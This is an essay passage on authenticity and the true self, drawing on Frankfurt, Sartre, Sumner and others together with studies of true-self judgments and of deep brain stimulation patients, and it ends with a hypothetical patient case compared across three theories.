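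Reality monitoring explains how a brain without a centre can sort its experiences into real and unreal well enough for everyday life. It may also explain why people dislike unreal experiences. In a comment on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a reader speculates that evolution gave people a check on whether their pleasures have real sources, because losing oneself in daydreams is bad for survival. If so, people would prefer real pleasures whether or not these were better for them. A hedonist can't rely much on this argument, since evolution would also have made pleasure seem good whether or not it was.

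Nozick held that contact with reality matters whether or not anybody wants it, and that people want it because it matters. He also thought that people want their emotions to fit the facts. The deceived man's joy in his family is a mistake, much like fear of a harmless spider. This explains why his joy is mistaken, but not why a mistaken joy should be worth less to him than a correct one.

Fred Feldman has shown that even a kind of hedonist can give contact with reality a role. On his truth-adjusted theory, only pleasures make a life good, but a pleasure counts for more when the thing it is about is true. If false pleasures count for a tenth as much as true ones, the cook's delight in his full dining room might be worth 10 units when the customers exist and 1 when they don't. Contact adds nothing by itself on this theory, so a person with derealisation who enjoys nothing gains nothing from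 being in touch with the world.

The same discount would be absurd for pain. After an amputation, many people feel severe pain in the missing hand. This pain is out of touch with reality, since it seems to be in something that no longer exists, but nobody thinks it is only a tenth as bad. A dreamed burn that hurts as much as a real one is just as bad while it lasts, although the real one also leaves an injured hand. Simple pleasures seem similar, since enjoying the taste of a strawberry doesn't appear to require a real strawberry. If contact with reality makes a difference, it is probably to experiences such as love, pride and discovery, in which people care about how things are as well as how they feel.

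## Whether an experience can be one's own without a central self

People care whether an experience is truly their own, as well as whether it is in touch with the world. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder may know her hands are clean but feel an overwhelming urge to wash them for the tenth time. In one sense the urge is obviously hers, because she feels it and the person at the next sink doesn't. Zahavi calls this for-me-ness. But if that person remarked that she must love washing her hands, she would say it was the illness and not her.

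In the self sense, a feeling or wish is authentic when it is truly the person's own, and the woman's urge to wash doesn't seem to be. The obvious explanation is that she has an inner self and the urge doesn't come from it. But if her mind has no centre, she may have no such self to be true to.

### An inner core

*The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, cites the American psychologist Carl Rogers as an influential believer in an inner self. Rogers thought people hide a real self behind a false front, and come closer to being that real self when they fully experience what they feel.

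A core like this could consist of traits and concerns that shape most of what a person does. These could depend on activity all over the brain, so the core needn't be a centre of experience, and Dennett and Kinsbourne's arguments against a Cartesian theatre don't count against it.

It is harder to say what belongs to the core. Witt and his colleagues have proposed that an attitude is central if many other attitudes change when it does. A woman who stops believing in God, for example, may also change her mind about marriage, death and how to spend Sundays. But as de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues point out in *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), her loss of faith could be authentic or inauthentic. She may have given up her faith after thinking it through, or a drug may have made her indifferent to everything. We can't tell which happened just from knowing that the attitude was central.

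### Owning a life without a core

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger discussed authenticity in *Being and Time* (1927) without assuming a central self. His term, *Eigentlichkeit*, comes from the German for "own". He thought that people mostly do what one does and enjoy what one enjoys, where "one" is nobody in particular. Facing the fact that they will die, and that nobody can die for them, can lead them to take over their lives as their own without discovering a hidden self. They may keep the same job and friends, but they now take responsibility for living that way.

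Jean-Paul Sartre went further and denied that people have a fixed nature. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943) he described a café waiter whose movements are a little too quick and precise. The man is playing at being a waiter, as if he were one in the way that a stone is a stone. Sartre called this kind of self-deception bad faith. In his view, someone who says "I can't speak up, I'm just a timid person" makes a similar mistake by treating a way of acting as a fact that settles how they must act.

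Sartre also told of a student who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. The student thought he should stay if he loved her enough. Sartre replied that the student could prove his love was strong enough only by staying, so he couldn't first look inside himself and then act on what he found.

This is plausible for large choices, but it doesn't explain much about the urge to wash. The woman didn't choose the urge, and she isn't deceiving herself when she disowns it.

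The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a more useful account of single desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, so he takes the drug against his will. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. For Frankfurt, a desire becomes a person's own when they endorse it, wherever it came from.

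Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire. If an addict's craving needs endorsement before it is truly his, his wish to be rid of it seems to need endorsement too, and so on without end. A central self that did the endorsing would stop the regress, but Frankfurt found another way. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he said that the higher desire needs no further approval if the person is satisfied with it, meaning that they have no tendency to change it. This satisfaction is a condition of the whole mind, so no one part has to give the final approval.

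People can be satisfied with desires that somebody else planted in them. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner addressed this problem by arguing that a person's life goes well to the extent that they are authentically happy with it, which requires their happiness to be informed and autonomous. Suppose a woman learns that her partner was unfaithful for years. Sumner lets her decide whether those years were good for her. If she now thinks her happiness rested on a lie, it counts for less, but if she honestly says she doesn't mind, it counts in full. Nozick, by contrast, would say that losing touch with reality was bad for her whatever she thought.

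The condition of autonomy excludes happiness that depends on manipulation or on an upbringing that left someone unable to question their situation. It can't exclude everything that people learn from others, or nobody would be autonomous. A cook who loves cooking because his grandmother did can still ask himself whether it is worth the long hours. If a hypnotist gave him a dread of stoves and made him unable to question it, the dread is not autonomous. Introspection may not reveal the difference, because the dread might feel as natural to him as his love of cooking.

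Marya Schechtman emphasises the story people tell about their lives, much as Dennett did when he called the self a centre of narrative gravity. On her account, a change belongs to a person's identity if they can explain how it fits into their story and the story doesn't contradict the obvious facts. De Haan and colleagues object that a patient might have two good stories about a new trait, one in which it is a side effect of treatment and another in which it is who she was all along.

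### What people call the true self

Psychologists have tested how people decide what belongs to somebody's true self. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes an earlier experiment by Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe. Some participants read about a man who felt disgust at homosexuality but concluded on reflection that it was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but concluded on reflection that it was wrong. Liberals tended to count only the tolerant belief as part of the man's true self, and conservatives only the disapproving one. If people identified the true self with reflection, as Frankfurt's theory suggests, they should have counted both beliefs, and if they identified it with feeling, they should have counted neither.

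Two other experiments from the same work had 130 and 201 participants. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated both online with 803 Americans. Each person first read twelve short descriptions of someone who had changed, four for the better, four for the worse and four in a morally neutral way, such as switching between cats and dogs. Half of the participants read the reverse of what the other half read, so a bad parent who became good in one version was a good parent who became bad in the other. They then rated, on a nine-point scale, how true the person was now being to the deepest part of themselves. Changes for the better scored 6.81 on average, neutral changes 5.74 and changes for the worse 5.23.

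They also had to say whether each change came from the person's true self, a "surface self" or neither. When a police officer changed for the better, 79% chose the true self, compared with 50% when he changed for the worse. But in a story about a boss, 44% chose the true self for the good change and 59% for the bad one, and in a story about a romantic partner there was no clear difference.

The other experiment used changes that conservatives or liberals were expected to like, such as an atheist becoming religious or a global warming denier starting to support the environment. Liberals gave the liberal changes 6.11 and the conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63. The conservatives' score for liberal changes may be fairly high because one of them was from greed to generosity, which most conservatives also admire.

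*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, reports the same tendency in people with a low opinion of humanity, and in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as the United States. Strohminger and colleagues add that Tibetan Buddhists, who explicitly deny that there is a self, also treat moral traits as the most essential part of a person. People evidently don't need to believe in a central self to think that some traits are more essential to a person than others.

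The experiments show a bias towards seeing the true self as good, and they mostly concern strangers in very short stories. Strohminger and colleagues' further claim that people are unwilling to regard anyone as bad deep down is too strong, because Lee and Feldman's participants attributed just over half of the changes for the worse to the true self.

If calling a trait authentic partly expresses approval of it, authenticity can't do much to explain why an experience is good. Someone who calls a man's kindness his true self because kindness is good can't then argue that his kindness is good because it is his true self. The bias is also a reason to be careful when a family says that a patient isn't himself any more, since they may partly mean that they dislike how he behaves.

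Strohminger and colleagues also conclude that the true self is a fiction, because what people count as part of it depends on their own values and no evidence seems able to refute these judgments. This is a good objection to the idea of a hidden core that is always virtuous, but it doesn't refute Frankfurt or Sumner. Whether the woman at the sink endorses her urge is a fact about her that doesn't depend on what an observer thinks of handwashing.

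### Feeling more or less oneself

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a device sends pulses of current through them. Doctors can adjust the current afterwards. They use the treatment for Parkinson's disease and, more rarely, for severe OCD that other treatments have not helped.

De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with OCD between 6 and 91 months after the operation. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they hadn't changed, and one said she was less herself. A patient the researchers call Lea said her compulsions used to come first, with her somewhere behind them, and that she was now in front.

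The patient who felt less herself had become short-tempered, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that this was new. For a time she had also wanted sex constantly, and the electric current made the desire feel as if it belonged to someone standing next to her. When doctors changed the current's settings, her desire returned to normal and felt like her own ("now it's me again").

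People can feel that a trait is their own without liking it. A patient called Janet spoke her mind more after the operation, lost friends, and took less interest in other people. She disliked some of these changes and wondered whether they suited her. Yet she thought this was probably who she really was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* describes a similar distinction among patients who benefited from stimulation. They felt reconnected with the person they had been before the illness, but still far from the person they wanted to be. The study involved only six patients and five carers.

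Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease. According to *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, they distinguished patients who felt treatment had damaged their old self from those who felt it had restored it. Having a machine in the brain doesn't always make people feel estranged. *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* mentions a man who cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

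We can't tell from these reports how common such changes are. De Haan and colleagues chose patients with varied experiences, sometimes because a therapist had recommended them, so 13 out of 18 is not an estimate for patients in general. The patients had also had behavioural therapy, and recovering from decades of illness might make anyone feel more like themselves. Expectation may matter too. In one trial for depression, 3 of 15 patients improved substantially with the current on, and so did 2 of 14 who only thought it was on, although a later trial found a difference. The case of the woman whose desire changed with the settings is better evidence for a direct effect of the current, but it is a single case.

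In 2018 Gilbert and two colleagues argued that ethicists had written a great deal about personality change after deep brain stimulation with very little first-hand evidence. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams*, a response to them, stresses that Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also alter mood and personality, which makes the effect of the electrodes hard to isolate. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the tests researchers use, describes a study in which personality traits improved in 35% of patients and worsened in another 35%, but a different study by the same researchers found no change. The evidence is still thin. Of the 77 works in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were reviews or opinions, 10 were interview studies and only 2 had quantitative data.

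The feeling of authenticity sometimes depends on the current, and this is enough to make it relevant to the question of a central self. A believer in an inner core can say that the right settings uncover it and the wrong ones obscure it. But the brain could equally produce the feeling when a person's reactions match what they have come to expect of themselves. Janet's uncertainty suggests that the feeling doesn't settle the matter even for the person who has it.

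### Feelings that people learn to have

The historian Boddice, in *Authenticity and the Dynamics of Experience*, rejects the idea of an inner core altogether. From birth, people learn from others what to feel and how to show it, through words, gestures, facial expressions and the objects around them. He cites research by Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues, who hold that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, using past experience and the concepts of its culture. Boddice concludes that no meaningful experience comes from biology alone, so people have no underlying experience untouched by culture to return to.

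He thinks people feel authentic when their feelings match, without effort, what their time and place expect. Suppose a man weeps at his father's funeral in a village where sons are supposed to weep. His grief feels natural to him, and he doesn't notice that he learned how to grieve. In a village where sons were expected not to weep, the same tears might have felt false or embarrassing.

Boddice's argument works well against its main target, historians who think they can understand people in the past by consulting their own feelings. It gives less support to the claim that nothing is truly a person's own, since people also learn their native language from others and can still use it to say what they think.

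One reply to Boddice is that the feeling of authenticity may reflect how well a wish or emotion fits with the rest of what a person values. Even if all of those values come from the person's culture, some wishes will fit with them better than others. Laura Ekstrom defended a related view in *A Coherence Theory of Autonomy* (1993), on which the preferences that are most a person's own are those that support one another. The patient with the constant desire for sex said something close to this when she said that it didn't fit with who she was. But the members of a cult may have values that fit together perfectly because the leader has removed everything that didn't. To explain what is wrong there, a defender of this reply probably has to add Sumner's requirement that people be able to question their values.

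### A new wish after treatment

A hypothetical woman, Marta, developed OCD at 13 and has electrodes implanted at 45. Within weeks she wants to tell people exactly what she thinks of them. She is delighted with this wish and wants to keep it. Her older sister remembers her as a timid child. Marta has always valued honesty, and she also values being gentle with people, though a little less.

On the core view, the wish is probably not Marta's, since there was no sign of it before she fell ill. But most 45-year-olds want things they didn't want at 12. A defender of this view could say that outspokenness was in Marta all along and OCD kept it from developing. That may be true, but one could say the same about almost any wish, and nobody knows what she would have been like without the illness.

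On the endorsement view, the wish is Marta's own because she is glad to have it and has no inclination to change. But the current may have produced the gladness too. If she finds the wish appalling at a lower setting, asking her which setting she prefers won't help, because her answer depends on the setting she is at when asked. Turning the current off may not give her a neutral point of view either, because her compulsions could return and take up all her attention. Sumner would ask whether she can still think critically about the wish, which is a sensible test, but stimulation could affect that ability too.

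On the fit view, Marta's wish is mostly hers because it suits her honesty, but less fully hers than if it didn't conflict with her gentleness. Fit can also change. If she loses her gentle friends and finds blunt ones, the wish will fit her better in ten years than it does now. This seems right for many things people grow into, such as a job or a faith, but less attractive for the cook with the planted dread of stoves, who could make the dread fit by opening a sandwich shop.

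Changing the details changes the answers:

| | Core view | Endorsement view | Fit view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta as described | Probably not hers | Hers | Mostly hers |
| The same, but she values gentleness far more than honesty | Probably not hers | Hers | Mostly not hers |
| She was outspoken as a child, and is now ashamed of the wish but still values honesty most | Hers | Not hers | Mostly hers |

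The disagreement matters for whether Marta benefits from getting what she wants. If the wish isn't hers, then apart from the relief, speaking her mind may do her no more good than a tenth wash does the woman at the sink. The disagreement matters much less for how Marta feels, since regarding the anxiety of OCD as alien doesn't make it easier to bear.
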